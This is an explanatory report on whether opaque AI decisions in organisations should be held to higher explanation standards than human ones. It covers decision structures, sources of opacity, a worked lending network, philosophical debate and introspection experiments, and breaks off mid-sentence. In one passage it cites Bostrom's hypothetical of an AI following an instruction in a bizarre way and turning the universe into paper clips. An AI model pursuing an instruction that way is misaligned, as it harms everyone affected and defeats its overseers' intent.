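# Opaque AI and explainable human decisions: what the evidence says for organisations

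## How human and machine decisions are compared

Organisations make many decisions in bulk, such as whom to lend to, which payments look fraudulent, which job applicants to interview and what price to show a customer. People once made nearly all of these decisions. Software now makes some and advises on others, and much of it uses machine learning, in which a computer fits a formula to past cases and applies it to new ones. In deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind image recognition and chatbots, the formula is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple calculations. Such systems are often accurate but hard to explain. The engineers who built a lending model can usually report how often it is right, but may not be able to say why it turned down a particular customer. A loan officer who turns down the same customer will give a reason if asked.

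How much that difference should count against the software depends partly on whether the loan officer's stated reason is the true one and whether the officer would decide the same way next week. The customer also has to wait for a person to read the file.

### Five factors and three structures

Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh (2019), in *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, compared people and algorithms on five factors and used the comparison to develop a scheme for combining the two. The first factor, specificity of the search space, is how exactly someone has to define the options before choosing. It is high for a lender that can only approve or refuse a loan and low for a board wondering what business to enter next. Interpretability is whether people can understand how and why a decision was reached. The size of the alternative set is the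 number of options, and speed is how long the decision takes. Replicability is whether the same case gets the same decision when it is presented again.

Replicability depends on the whole process, including data entry. A fixed formula gives the same output for the same input, but people have to enter that input. Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives the example of COMPAS, proprietary software that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information about each person. If staff mistype one item in a hundred, more than half of the forms will contain an error, and two people with identical histories can receive different decisions.

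In full delegation, one of the scheme's three structures, the algorithm decides and nobody reviews the individual case. Giulia Carpanese's thesis *Contingent Views on AI Adoption in Organizational Decision Making* summarises the scheme and gives the examples of fraud detection and dynamic pricing, in which software resets prices as conditions change. In both, people can specify the algorithm's goal exactly, and a human check on every case would cause a harmful delay. Shrestha and colleagues recommend full delegation when the search space is specific, there are many alternatives, speed is critical, replicability is desirable, and accuracy matters more than interpretability.

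In a sequential hybrid, one party narrows the options and the other chooses among them. Suppose an algorithm cuts two thousand job applications to twenty and a recruiter picks from the twenty. The organisation regains a person who can give reasons for the final choice, but the process takes longer and is somewhat less replicable. Carpanese also points out that the recruiter never sees the suitable candidates whom the algorithm removed. The order can also be reversed. An investment committee might shortlist five companies and leave an algorithm to work through the records of each, which makes sense when there are few options and plenty of data on each. Whether anyone can interpret the outcome then depends on whether a person reviews it after the algorithm has finished, which again takes time.

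In the aggregated structure, people and an algorithm each reach a judgement, and a rule such as a majority vote or a weighted average combines them. The usual example is Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital firm that in effect treated an algorithm named VITAL as a member of its board. VITAL handled the quantitative data while the human members weighed ethics and reputation. The algorithm does not start from human work, as it does when people go first, so it is less likely to amplify their biases. *Human-AI Ensembles* (Choudhary et al., 2023) defines a narrower arrangement in which the person and the algorithm tackle the same task instead of dividing it. This is meant to improve accuracy, since two decision makers who make different mistakes can correct each other. The VITAL board hardly fits that definition, because the algorithm and the human members assessed different things.

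Shrestha and colleagues based this conceptual framework on the general strengths of people and algorithms, and published it in August 2019, before capable language models existed. Systems for pricing and fraud detection each do one task, whereas a language model accepts a loosely worded question, which makes the first factor less of a constraint. It also writes out reasons for its answer, which looks at first like interpretability. The following sections test the framework's claims that people offer interpretability and algorithms offer speed and replicability.

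A later briefing, *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (June 2026), from the information systems research centre MIT CISR, divides decisions between people and AI by ambiguity and risk. Risk is a notable addition because none of the five factors measures the harm a wrong decision would do. Jemielniak raises a more basic objection in *The Optimization Trap*, arguing that AI often makes consequential decisions in organisations less rational even while it improves their accuracy, speed and consistency. On this view, AI succeeds at something narrower than the organisation needs, and this is mistaken for overall success. The argument is a useful caution against treating the factors as a measure of overall decision quality, since a lender that instantly and wrongly refuses the same good customer every time would score well on speed and replicability.

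### Where opacity comes from

A system lacks interpretability, or is a black box, when people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it turns one into the other. This opacity depends on the observer, so the same lending model can be opaque to the customer and clear to the statistician who wrote it. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity.

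The first kind of opacity is secrecy. A company or state agency hides its method to protect a commercial advantage or to stop people from gaming the system. COMPAS is opaque in this way. Rudin reports that its risk score does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to factor that in themselves. She suspects that many judges do not know about this omission, which would be obvious to anyone who could see the formula.

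Burrell's second source of opacity is lack of expertise. Reading and writing code is a specialist skill, so even if a bank published all the code for its lending software, most of its customers would not understand it. The third source is complexity, which arises from machine learning itself. The computer optimises over many variables at once, and the result may not resemble any reasoning that even an expert could follow.

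An organisation has to know whether the opacity it faces comes from secrecy, lack of expertise or complexity, because the remedies are very different. Disclosure, or an auditor with access, deals with secrecy. Training staff or hiring experts deals with lack of expertise. None of these does much about complexity. A firm that buys a deep learning system from a vendor may well face all three problems, and negotiating access to the code would remove only the secrecy.

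### A network small enough to read

Complexity is hard to picture, because each step inside a neural network is easy. A lending example with two inputs shows where the difficulty starts. Take a customer's income and debt, both in tens of thousands of euros. A simple scorecard computes

score = income − debt

and the bank approves the loan if the score is 0 or above. One unit of income adds a point and one unit of debt removes a point, for every customer alike.

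A neural network consists of units. Shrestha, Krishna and von Krogh (2020), in *Augmenting organizational decision-making with deep learning algorithms*, a tutorial for managers, describe what a unit does: it multiplies each input by a number, its weight, adds up the results, and puts the sum through an "activation function" that is not a straight line. A common choice keeps the sum if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative, which mathematicians write as max(0, sum). With two such units, a lending network might compute

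score = max(0, income − debt) − 2 · max(0, debt − 2)

and again the bank approves at 0 or above. The first unit measures how far income exceeds debt. The second measures how far debt exceeds 2, and the network subtracts that excess twice over.

| Debt | Income | Scorecard | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2, approve | 2, approve |
| 2 | 2 | 0, approve | 0, approve |
| 4 | 4 | 0, approve | −4, refuse |
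| 4 | 2 | −2, refuse | −4, refuse |
| 4 | 8 | 4, approve | 0, approve |
| 4 | 6 | 2, approve | −2, refuse |

With debt at 2, cutting income from 4 to 2 lowers the network's score by 2, just as it lowers the scorecard's. With debt at 4, the same cut does not change the network's score, because income does not exceed debt before or after the cut and the first unit gives zero both times. Income still matters for customers with a debt of 4, since cutting it from 8 to 6 turns an approval into a refusal. The effect of a given cut in income is therefore the same for every customer in the scorecard, but in the network it depends on the customer.

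A patient reader can still understand this network by listing the cases. When both units give a positive number, the score is income − 3 · debt + 4. When only the first does, it is income − debt; when only the second does, it is 4 − 2 · debt; when neither does, it is 0. The list also shows that any customer with a debt of 2 or less gets the loan, even with no income. A bank would want to know this before using the network, but it is easy to miss in the formula.

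### What changes with scale

The small network contains nine numbers, including the constant that each unit adds to its sum, and three of the nine are zero. The image-recognition network ResNet50 has 25 million, according to the tutorial by Shrestha and colleagues, and BERT, Google's 2018 language model, has 350 million. Large language models now have billions. A person reading one number per second nonstop would need about 290 days to read all of ResNet50's and about 32 years to read a billion.

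The number of cases is a bigger problem than reading time. The small network was readable because its two units, each either at zero or above it, gave only four cases. Each additional unit can double the number of combinations, so ten units can have up to 1,024 and thirty can have more than a billion. With only two inputs, most of these combinations could never occur, but having hundreds of inputs largely removes that limit. A statement that holds for one customer may then fail for the next, who falls under a different combination, and nobody can list all the combinations to show where it fails.

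In larger networks, the parts also stop matching concepts people can name. A banker understands income and debt, but in one of the tutorial's case studies the inputs are the 784 grey values in a small picture of a shirt or a shoe, and no single grey value means anything. Later layers take their inputs from earlier layers, and Shrestha and colleagues stress that no engineer designs the features that emerge along the way, such as edges and arrangements of edges. Someone who isolates one unit in the middle of a large network may have no word for what raises or lowers its output. A single weight is no more informative, because its meaning depends on the unit it multiplies. The −2 in the lending network means "count excess debt double" only because it multiplies the unit for excess debt, whereas in a deep network the unit a weight multiplies depends on hundreds of others.

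Anyone who has a model's weights can still rerun a decision and check each multiplication. Researchers therefore distinguish levels of transparency, but they can misunderstand one another because they use the same terms differently. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) separates simulatability, which concerns the whole model, from decomposability, which concerns its parts, and algorithmic transparency, which concerns the procedure that trained it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses the same three terms but applies algorithmic transparency to the mathematical route from input to output. Under that definition, a network with a billion published weights could arguably be called transparent even if nobody can explain why it refused a loan. The same paper acknowledges that interpretability remains ill-defined.

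Simulatability is the level that matters most to an organisation that has to answer for individual decisions. A model is simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output for a given input. Size matters more here than the type of model. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) does not treat linear formulas and decision trees as always simulatable, or neural networks as never simulatable, and the example of the two-unit lender supports this. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a very large collection of simple rules is also too much for a person to follow.

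### Interpretable models, explanations and justifications

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it turns its inputs into its output. Designers make a model interpretable by limiting its form in advance. They may allow only a handful of variables, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, or require that the score never falls when income rises. Rudin holds that no single definition of interpretability can serve every field, because what makes a model readable to a cardiologist may be useless to a judge.

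With post-hoc explanation, the organisation keeps its black-box model, and a separate method or the model itself produces an account of the output afterwards. Lipton distinguishes between asking how a model works and asking what else we can learn from it. Post-hoc explanation addresses the second question. Rudin criticises explanations that use a second, simpler model to imitate the first. If the simpler model agrees with the original in 90 per cent of cases, it misrepresents the original in the other 10 per cent, and the user does not know which cases those are.

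An explanation can closely match a model's outputs without describing how the model produced them, as Rudin shows with COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of the software's scores that included race, and they concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an imitation can use race to reproduce scores that the original computed without it. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS computes its scores without race. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation states what actually produced the decision. Rudin also argues that explanations of black boxes must be wrong, because a perfectly faithful one would be identical to the model. That is persuasive for an explanation that has to cover every case, but less so for a single decision. For a customer with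 an income of 8 and a debt of 4, the small network computes exactly income − 3 · debt + 4, and this formula is a correct explanation of that decision even though it leaves out the other three cases. Explanation methods are meant to produce local statements like this one, and testing is needed to establish whether those statements are accurate.

A justification, unlike an explanation, gives reasons that support a decision whether or not they caused it. Suppose the bank refuses a customer with an income of 4 and a debt of 4, and writes that people who owe a full year's income often fail to repay. If that claim is correct, it justifies the refusal, even if the software actually based its decision on the customer's postcode. An engineer looking for a fault therefore needs the explanation. A customer who wants to know whether the bank had good grounds may be satisfied with the justification, though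 perhaps not after learning that the software used the postcode. What the law requires the bank to provide is a separate question.

Business guidance tends to blur the difference between justifying a decision and explaining how it was reached. TRAIBER.NRW's *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide for smaller companies from a publicly funded German project, first describes explainable AI as making AI decisions more transparent and "providing justifications that humans can understand", and soon afterwards as showing how a system arrives at a decision. A system could justify its decisions well without showing how it reached them. Similarly, a loan officer's stated reasons may be excellent grounds for a refusal even if they played no part in it. When people say that a human decision maker can explain a decision, they may mean only that the person can defend it, which is much easier to check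 than whether the stated reasons led to the decision.

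## Arguments over whether AI should explain itself better than people do

If a loan officer can defend a refusal without knowing what caused it, a bank may wonder why its software should have to do more. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspected that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. An opponent, Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, puts their reasoning into three steps, which run roughly as follows:

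1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as the people who make decisions.
2. If that is so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from opaque AI.
3. The demand for more transparency is therefore a mistake.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. Psychology and computer science can help assess the claim that software is as transparent as people, but whether equal transparency justifies equal standards is mainly a moral question.

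### Explaining software by its aims

Zerilli and colleagues want organisations to explain software the way people usually explain one another, by citing beliefs and aims. They object to demands for an account of its "architectural innards".

They take this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. Zerilli's later solo paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, describes all three. The physical stance uses the laws of physics, which is possible for anything but usually far too laborious. The design stance uses what the parts are for, as a mechanic does with a diagram of a chainsaw. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it ought to do, given what it believes and wants. Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. Its opponent can predict many of its moves by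 assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win, without knowing anything about its circuits. Official reasons often take the same form, as when a judge passes a lenient sentence because she wants to rehabilitate the offender and believes that he is remorseful.

Zerilli argues that an explanation of this form is often sufficient for assessing whether an automated decision was justified, provided that it also tracks the system's behaviour. By his standard, the stated reasons should predict the system's outputs at least as accurately as people's reasons predict their decisions. This is stricter than demanding justification alone, because a bank could invent an admirable reason for every refusal even if none of those reasons predicted the next refusal.

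The two-unit lending network described earlier approves a loan when max(0, income − debt) − 2 · max(0, debt − 2) is 0 or above. The bank might explain that its software aims to avoid defaults, and regards a customer who owes more than 2 as safe only if her income is at least twice her debt. That explanation is right about every customer who owes 2 or less and every customer who owes exactly 4. But the network approves a customer with an income of 5 and a debt of 3, who should be refused according to the explanation, and refuses one with an income of 13 and a debt of 6, who should be approved. An explanation in terms of aims and beliefs can therefore fit every case someone checks and still be wrong about others. Zerilli's standard tolerates some errors of this kind, because people's reasons are imperfect guides too, but that may not help a customer who raised her income to 13 because of the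 bank's explanation and was still refused.

### Whether people are as opaque as software

People are opaque in some respects. Hill summarises the case that many human decisions come from hunches the decision maker cannot trace, and that the reasons people give afterwards often don't match how they decided. Zerilli classes people with convolutional networks, the neural networks behind much image recognition, as systems too complex for anyone to follow even part by part. Experiments on introspection support some of this. But showing that people are often wrong about their reasons would not establish the premise, which requires software to match people in every respect in which people are transparent.

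People may have an advantage over AI because giving a reason can shape their later decisions. A loan officer who says he refused a customer because her income was too low can expect questions from colleagues if he approves a poorer customer with the same debts the next day. He therefore has a motive to decide later cases in line with that reason, which makes it a fair guide to those cases even if it was a rationalisation of the first one. Philosophers call this effect mindshaping. A post-hoc explanation of a black-box model has no such effect, because producing the explanation does not change how the model decides later cases. A bank could compensate by checking later decisions against the reasons it has already given. The human advantage also depends on how faithfully officers keep to their reasons, which may vary with how closely they are watched.

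One advantage of software is that a bank can rerun a refused application with a slightly higher income, or a thousand times with a different change each time, and see which changes lead to approval. It cannot test a loan officer this way, because he remembers the case and may guess which answer would make him look consistent. Repeated runs show how the model behaves but not why, though someone worried about discrimination might well prefer them to an officer's sincere denial. It seems too sweeping to claim either that software is at least as transparent as people or that it is less transparent.

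### Whether equal opacity calls for equal standards

The second premise relies on people already accepting human decision makers even though they are opaque. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes an apparent inconsistency: nobody requires judges, recruiters and doctors to explain every decision, yet some US states require companies that use hiring algorithms to explain the steps of the process.

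Robbins points out in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that people have to explain a decision only when that particular decision calls for an explanation. He would treat AI similarly, by attaching the requirement to the result and not to the process that produced it. For a lender, this is little easier to meet than a general requirement of explainability. Any refusal might turn out to call for an explanation, so the lender has to know before it starts using the system that it could explain all of them.

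Human decision makers also work inside institutions. A judge gives written reasons, and a higher court can compare them with the evidence and the law. A bank keeps a file that a supervisor can reopen. These arrangements partly make up for the opacity of individual minds, which suggests that the fair comparison is between an organisation that uses people and one that uses software. Both sides can use this point, however. An appeal court never sees the judge's mental processes and relies on the written reasons, so a defender of equal standards can ask why a reviewer could not do the same with software.

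Privacy is another reason to treat AI and people differently. It limits how far an employer may probe its employees' thinking, whereas inspecting a model does not wrong the model. An organisation may therefore demand more openness from software than from employees, though the benefits of the extra openness may not outweigh its drawbacks.

Ross (2022) notes in *AI and the expert* that some philosophers acknowledge a double standard and defend it. Malfunctions are probably their clearest case. Suppose a customer leaves the income box on a form blank, the software reads the blank as zero, and the bank refuses her a loan despite her large salary. An explanation by beliefs and aims would be that the software took her to have no income and wanted to avoid a default. That is correct, but it does not help the bank repair the fault. Somebody has to take the design stance and find the step at which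 blanks become zeros. Loan officers make mistakes too, but the bank can usually only retrain them or move them to other work. It can repair software, and until it does, the same fault will affect every form with a blank income box.

Zerilli accepts that some cases require deeper explanations than beliefs and aims can provide. He also limits his argument to explanations meant to justify decisions, because most research on explainable AI is about that kind. His argument therefore leaves a large exception for anyone who has to maintain a system.

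Hill is willing to grant that software is as transparent as people, but he rejects the inference that AI therefore need not explain itself better than people do. He argues that the hidden process must be stable, uniform and safe. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar environments, so experience gives a good idea of what they will and will not do, whereas opaque AI changes fast, learns from very different data and serves very different goals. He starts with an extreme scenario from writers such as Nick Bostrom, who fear that an AI could follow an instruction in some bizarre way and turn the universe into paper clips. The hidden processes in human minds, Hill argues, do not lead to that decision.

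Hill's more ordinary example is discrimination. Zerilli and colleagues answer worries about bias by pointing out that people are biased too, and they compare compulsory software updates to professionals' continuing education. Hill considers this a powerful reply to the fear that software will copy human racism, but it does not address the fear that software will find new forms of racism and new ways to hide them. He also denies that he is prejudiced against machines. He would not entrust decisions to new kinds of humans either, if they evolved as fast as AI and in as many environments, and if their thinking might be as indifferent to human concerns.

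This argument is persuasive for a system that a bank installed last month, but less so for a lending model the bank has left unchanged for ten years, because that model is more stable than any officer and the bank has had time to observe it. People may also not be uniform in their individual decisions, since two officers may read the same file differently. Hill demands transparency because opaque processes are dangerous, but extensive testing might also reduce the danger. He does show that plausible reasons given after the fact are a poor safeguard, since on his account they would help to disguise a dangerous process.

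### What a decision maker owes the person judged

On one view, anyone who decides something important about another person owes that person due consideration, which means taking in the relevant facts about her and giving them appropriate weight. A bank officer who merely passes on a black-box score cannot do this, because he does not know which facts the model used or how heavily they counted. He cannot tell, for example, whether it ignored the fact that a customer's debts date from an illness she has since recovered from. On this view, she may have a complaint about how the bank treated her even if the software is safe, stable and right about her.

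Defenders of equal standards can respond that an officer who acts on a hunch does not know what influenced him either. That is a fair criticism of an officer who barely glances at the file. One who reads it carefully has attended to the customer's circumstances, even if he later misreports what decided the case, so due consideration does not require accurate introspection. It does require the reading to make some difference to the decision. If he had made up his mind on seeing her address, he did not give the rest of the file due consideration, even if he read it.

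A bank that uses software can do some of the considering in advance, by choosing which facts the model may use and testing how it treats people in unusual circumstances. It can also have an officer hear appeals. Except in those appeals, the bank is considering types of customer rather than each person, and people may reasonably disagree about whether this is enough.

*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) raises a different objection, that opacity can threaten the autonomy of the people a decision affects, even when the algorithm performs excellently and the organisation treats its results as negotiable. A customer who is refused a loan and does not know what counted against her cannot tell whether to pay off debt, look for better-paid work or try another bank. She would be in the same position if a loan officer refused her without explanation, so the argument supports demanding transparency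 without holding AI to a higher standard than people. It does not require full transparency, because she can plan without knowing everything about how the model works.

How to draw that limit is less clear. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* doubts that explanations that cite beliefs and aims can set it, since many philosophers deny that current algorithms have either. Dennett's theory offers a way round this, because it counts anything as an intentional system if treating it as an agent makes it usefully predictable. The customer could then plan around the software's supposed aims, whether or not it has any, as long as the predictions are good.

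### Trust without seeing inside

Ross thinks that people call for transparency mainly because they want to know whether a system deserves their trust, and that other evidence of trustworthiness could also tell them this. The way people trust each other seems to support this view. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) points out that the human brain remains largely mysterious, yet people trust one another's decisions, often more than they trust AI. The paper concludes that organisations often do not need to explain a model's internal mechanism to build trust in it. They may not always need trust either, because they can observe and measure what the model does.

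The comparison gives too little attention to the difference between brains and minds. A customer who trusts her bank manager knows nothing about the manager's neurons, but knows a good deal about what people in that job want and what they risk by lying. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman into how people use words for trust. He distinguishes performance trust, which concerns whether something is capable and reliable, from moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. People tend to care about performance when they deal with machines, and about both when they deal with one another.

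Wood illustrates the difference with weapons. One system may reliably find and strike enemy vehicles but take no account of civilians nearby, while another may strike less reliably because its designers built in safeguards to protect civilians. Neither can sensibly be called more trustworthy until someone specifies the kind of trust and the mission. A lender could face a milder version of this choice if a model predicted repayment very well by detecting signs of illness in customers' spending. The model's record would be grounds for performance trust but would not resolve the moral objection to using those signs.

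Wood suggests that people who use opaque and autonomous systems in medicine and war should think of themselves as handlers, like dog handlers, rather than users. A customs officer cannot follow how a dog detects drugs, but she can train with it, learn when it is unreliable, and take responsibility for acting on its signal. The change of role is meant to make clear that people are responsible for what the system does. Wood admits that the analogy is imperfect and offers it as a starting point. It suits a professional who works closely with one system and sees the results. In a bank where software decides thousands of applications a day and nobody looks at most of them, it is hard to say who the handler is.

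The refused customer needs a different model of trust, and Ross comes closer to providing one. She argues that AI should be compared with experts rather than ordinary reasoners. People expect an ordinary reasoner to give reasons that most others can follow, but they do not expect this of an expert. It is reasonable for people to leave home because of a meteorologist's hurricane warning that they cannot check, and a patient would need something like medical training to follow all of a doctor's reasoning. Society benefits most from expertise when the stakes are high, so a rule against relying on opaque judgements in such cases would sacrifice much of that benefit.

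Ross does not think this justifies using opaque AI everywhere. She warns that a model without access to race may combine postcode and university in a way that amounts to judging people by race. The comparison with experts is also imperfect, because doctors can follow one another's reasoning and patients rely on that. Ross acknowledges that for very complex models, there may be nobody who understands what each piece of data contributes to the result. A patient who trusts such a model has to rely on its results instead. Whether proven results can replace an explanation is a separate argument.

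### Opacity that suits the organisation

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, consider organisations that want to be opaque. A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, but has interests of its own that the principal cannot easily monitor. Cofone and Strandburg treat those who develop and deploy decision software as, to varying degrees, agents of the public. A lender that keeps its method secret can skimp on testing or tune the system for its own benefit, and the public will have trouble finding out.

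Cofone and Strandburg accept that concerns about gaming and trade secrets can be good reasons for secrecy. Applicants may waste effort on looking creditworthy, which also makes the scores less informative, and companies may innovate less if competitors can copy them. But a company with something to hide has reason to make the same claims, so they would not leave the decision about disclosure to the company. They also define gaming narrowly, as socially undesirable behaviour that wins people outcomes they do not deserve, so a customer who pays off her debt after learning that it counts heavily is not gaming the score.

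Cofone and Strandburg propose first checking a system's error profile, the pattern of its mistakes across groups and types of outcome. Suppose a lender gets 100 out of every 1,000 applications wrong. If 50 of the mistakes are loans that customers fail to repay and 50 are refusals of people who would have repaid, the pattern raises no suspicion. If 5 are bad loans and 95 are wrongful refusals, the lender may have tuned the system to protect itself at the expense of the people it turned away. But the imbalance could have an innocent reason, such as a bad loan costing far more than a good one earns. Cofone and Strandburg would therefore have strong imbalances create only a rebuttable presumption, under which the lender has to disclose more unless it can justify the pattern.

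Cofone and Strandburg regard error rates as a low-risk way to decide when a system needs further scrutiny, because publishing them neither exposes trade secrets nor helps anyone to game the system. In lending, however, it is hard to measure how often customers are wrongly refused, since nobody can observe whether they would have repaid. Any disclosures that follow can differ by audience. A lender might tell customers which factors matter most and describe its training data to a regulator, while keeping the exact formula from competitors. Cofone and Strandburg believe that such disclosures can be useful even for models that are technically inscrutable. One of their examples is Amazon's CV-screening algorithm, which systematically disadvantaged women. Amazon discovered the bias by testing the system, which does not require understanding how the model works.

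Their argument concerns secrecy, not complexity, so it does not show that neural networks are more opaque than minds. It also applies beyond software, since an employer can keep its interview scoring secret for equally bad reasons. But automation may remove a safeguard that made human opacity easier to accept. A bank that wanted hundreds of officers to turn away a certain group would have to instruct them, and some might refuse or talk to a journalist. With software, it would need only a few engineers. This is a reason to ask more of an organisation when it automates, even if its officers know little about their own minds.

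### The empirical claims in the dispute

Some of the disagreement, including that about due consideration, would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Much of the rest depends on claims researchers can test.

The case for equal standards depends on people being poor at reporting why they made their decisions. According to Young, Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think that people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions. If so, the double standard comes partly from an illusion, although it might still be justified on other grounds. Zerilli's version of the case also compares how well explanations predict decisions. It would fail if officers' stated reasons predicted their later decisions much better than explanations of a model predict the model's decisions.

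Hill's argument requires human judgement to be stable and fairly uniform. If officers disagree widely with one another, or with their own decisions a month later, this part of his argument is weaker, though he could still argue that software makes stranger errors. His argument also requires testing to miss some of those errors, because a bank that could find them all by testing would have less need for transparency.

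The argument for relying on a system's track record holds only if the system keeps performing well when customers or economic conditions change. Explanations help only if they are accurate and people use them well, and an officer who sees a convincing explanation might stop checking. Cofone and Strandburg's proposal depends on how much applicants would game a disclosed system and on whether organisations make better decisions when they have to disclose more.

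## Experiments on whether people know why they decided

Psychologists can test whether people know why they decided by changing one detail of a situation for some people and not others, then comparing any effect on their choices with the reasons they give. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed studies of this kind in *Telling More Than We Can Know* and added several of their own. They concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices.

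### Stockings and detergents

In their most famous study, Nisbett and Wilson ran what looked like a consumer survey. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position might have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson had found the effect by accident, and could only guess that shoppers wait to choose until they have looked along the whole row.

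In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. Across eight such tests, learning the pairs doubled the average share of students who gave the expected answer, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the words had probably influenced them, but these answers did not match the real effect. For some target words, nobody reported an influence. For at least one other, the number of students who reported an influence was more than twice the number the pairs had probably affected.

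A student who said he answered "Tide" because his mother used it was not necessarily wrong. On those averages, about half of the students who gave an expected answer would have given it without the word pairs, and nobody can tell which students those were.

People also reported being influenced by things that had no detectable effect. Some students rated a film they had watched while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings, but 55 per cent said it had lowered at least one. Others read a harrowing scene from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86 per cent of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Readers who had not seen the description predicted almost the same effect that the others reported.

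That last result supports Nisbett and Wilson's explanation that people asked for the cause of a reaction rely on a general theory of what usually causes such reactions. That theory is often right. Someone who turns down a flat because of the rent will probably say so, because rent is a prominent and plausible reason. On this account, self-reports fail when the real cause is inconspicuous or seems irrelevant.

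Nisbett and Wilson say that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their studies therefore show that people can be badly mistaken about their reasons, but not how often they are. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reassessment of the stocking study, argues that sceptical readings mistake what introspection is about. For example, a shopper who said that the last pair felt softest might have been right about how it felt to her and wrong only about why. This is not much help to a bank, because a loan officer who truthfully reports that an applicant seemed unreliable has not explained what made the applicant seem that way.

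### Reasons for choices people did not make

Comparisons between groups cannot show that any one person's reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues used a card trick to show this for individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 participants fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph. After the participant pointed to a face, the experimenter laid the pictures face down, slid the hidden card across the table and covered the original with his sleeve. The participant picked up a picture of the woman they had rejected and had to explain at once why they had chosen her.

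There were 354 switches, excluding those for two participants who saw through the trick because it was performed clumsily. Participants noticed 46 of them, or 13 per cent, at the time. The total was no more than 26 per cent when Johansson and colleagues added every switch that people claimed afterwards to have noticed. Participants noticed somewhat more often when they had more time to choose, but it made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. The researchers call this failure to notice a switch "choice blindness".

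Some participants certainly invented their reasons, because they cited a feature that only the face they had not chosen had. A few were plainly describing their original choice, such as someone who praised a woman's smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Johansson and colleagues had independent raters score the explanations without telling them which ones followed a switch. The raters found the explanations for switched choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real ones.

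The experiment shows that a manager or a customer should not take confidence and detail as signs that a reason is true. It does not establish that people also make up their ordinary explanations, which Johansson and colleagues mention as a radical reading. Someone who can invent a reason for a choice they did not make may still know the reasons for the choices they did make. People also overestimate their ability to notice a switch. Of the participants who missed every switch, 84 per cent believed that they would have noticed one.

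Choosing between photographs of strangers has no consequences, and Johansson and colleagues do not doubt that most participants would have caught the switches if told to look for them. But *People confabulate with high confidence* notes that other researchers have found choice blindness in economic, political and moral choices. The paper links confabulation, which means sincerely giving an invented reason, to decisions with weak internal support. If that is right, a loan officer is more likely to confabulate about a borderline application than a clear one. Borderline applicants may also have the most use for an explanation, because a small change could have got them the loan.

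### Inferring weights from many choices

Researchers can also check stated reasons against a long series of decisions by the same person. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) describe judgement analysis, or policy capturing, as a way to recover the consistent policy behind someone's inconsistent judgements. The researcher collects the person's decisions on many cases, all described by the same factors, and calculates which weights on those factors best predict the decisions. If a loan officer's approvals rise steeply with income and hardly change with debt, he gives income more weight than debt, even if he says otherwise. A single decision could not reveal this, because many different sets of weights would have led to it.

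Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, recruited 300 people for each of three studies. Every participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes, such as a home's size and the quality of its kitchen. Participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards they rated how much each attribute had mattered to them.

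In the standard model of such choices, a person multiplies each attribute's score by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20. Home A scores 0.8 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.4 and 0.9.

A = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.62

B = 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.48

This person picks A, but many people take shortcuts. Someone who counts both attributes equally gets 0.9 for A and 1.3 for B, and picks B. Others consider only one attribute, or note which home is better on each attribute but not by how much. Only 40 per cent of the participants in these studies used the full weighted sum, but much of the earlier research assumed that everyone did. Morris and colleagues think this assumption probably led researchers to misjudge how well people know their own choices. They therefore worked out which method best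 fitted each participant before comparing the inferred weights with the reported ones.

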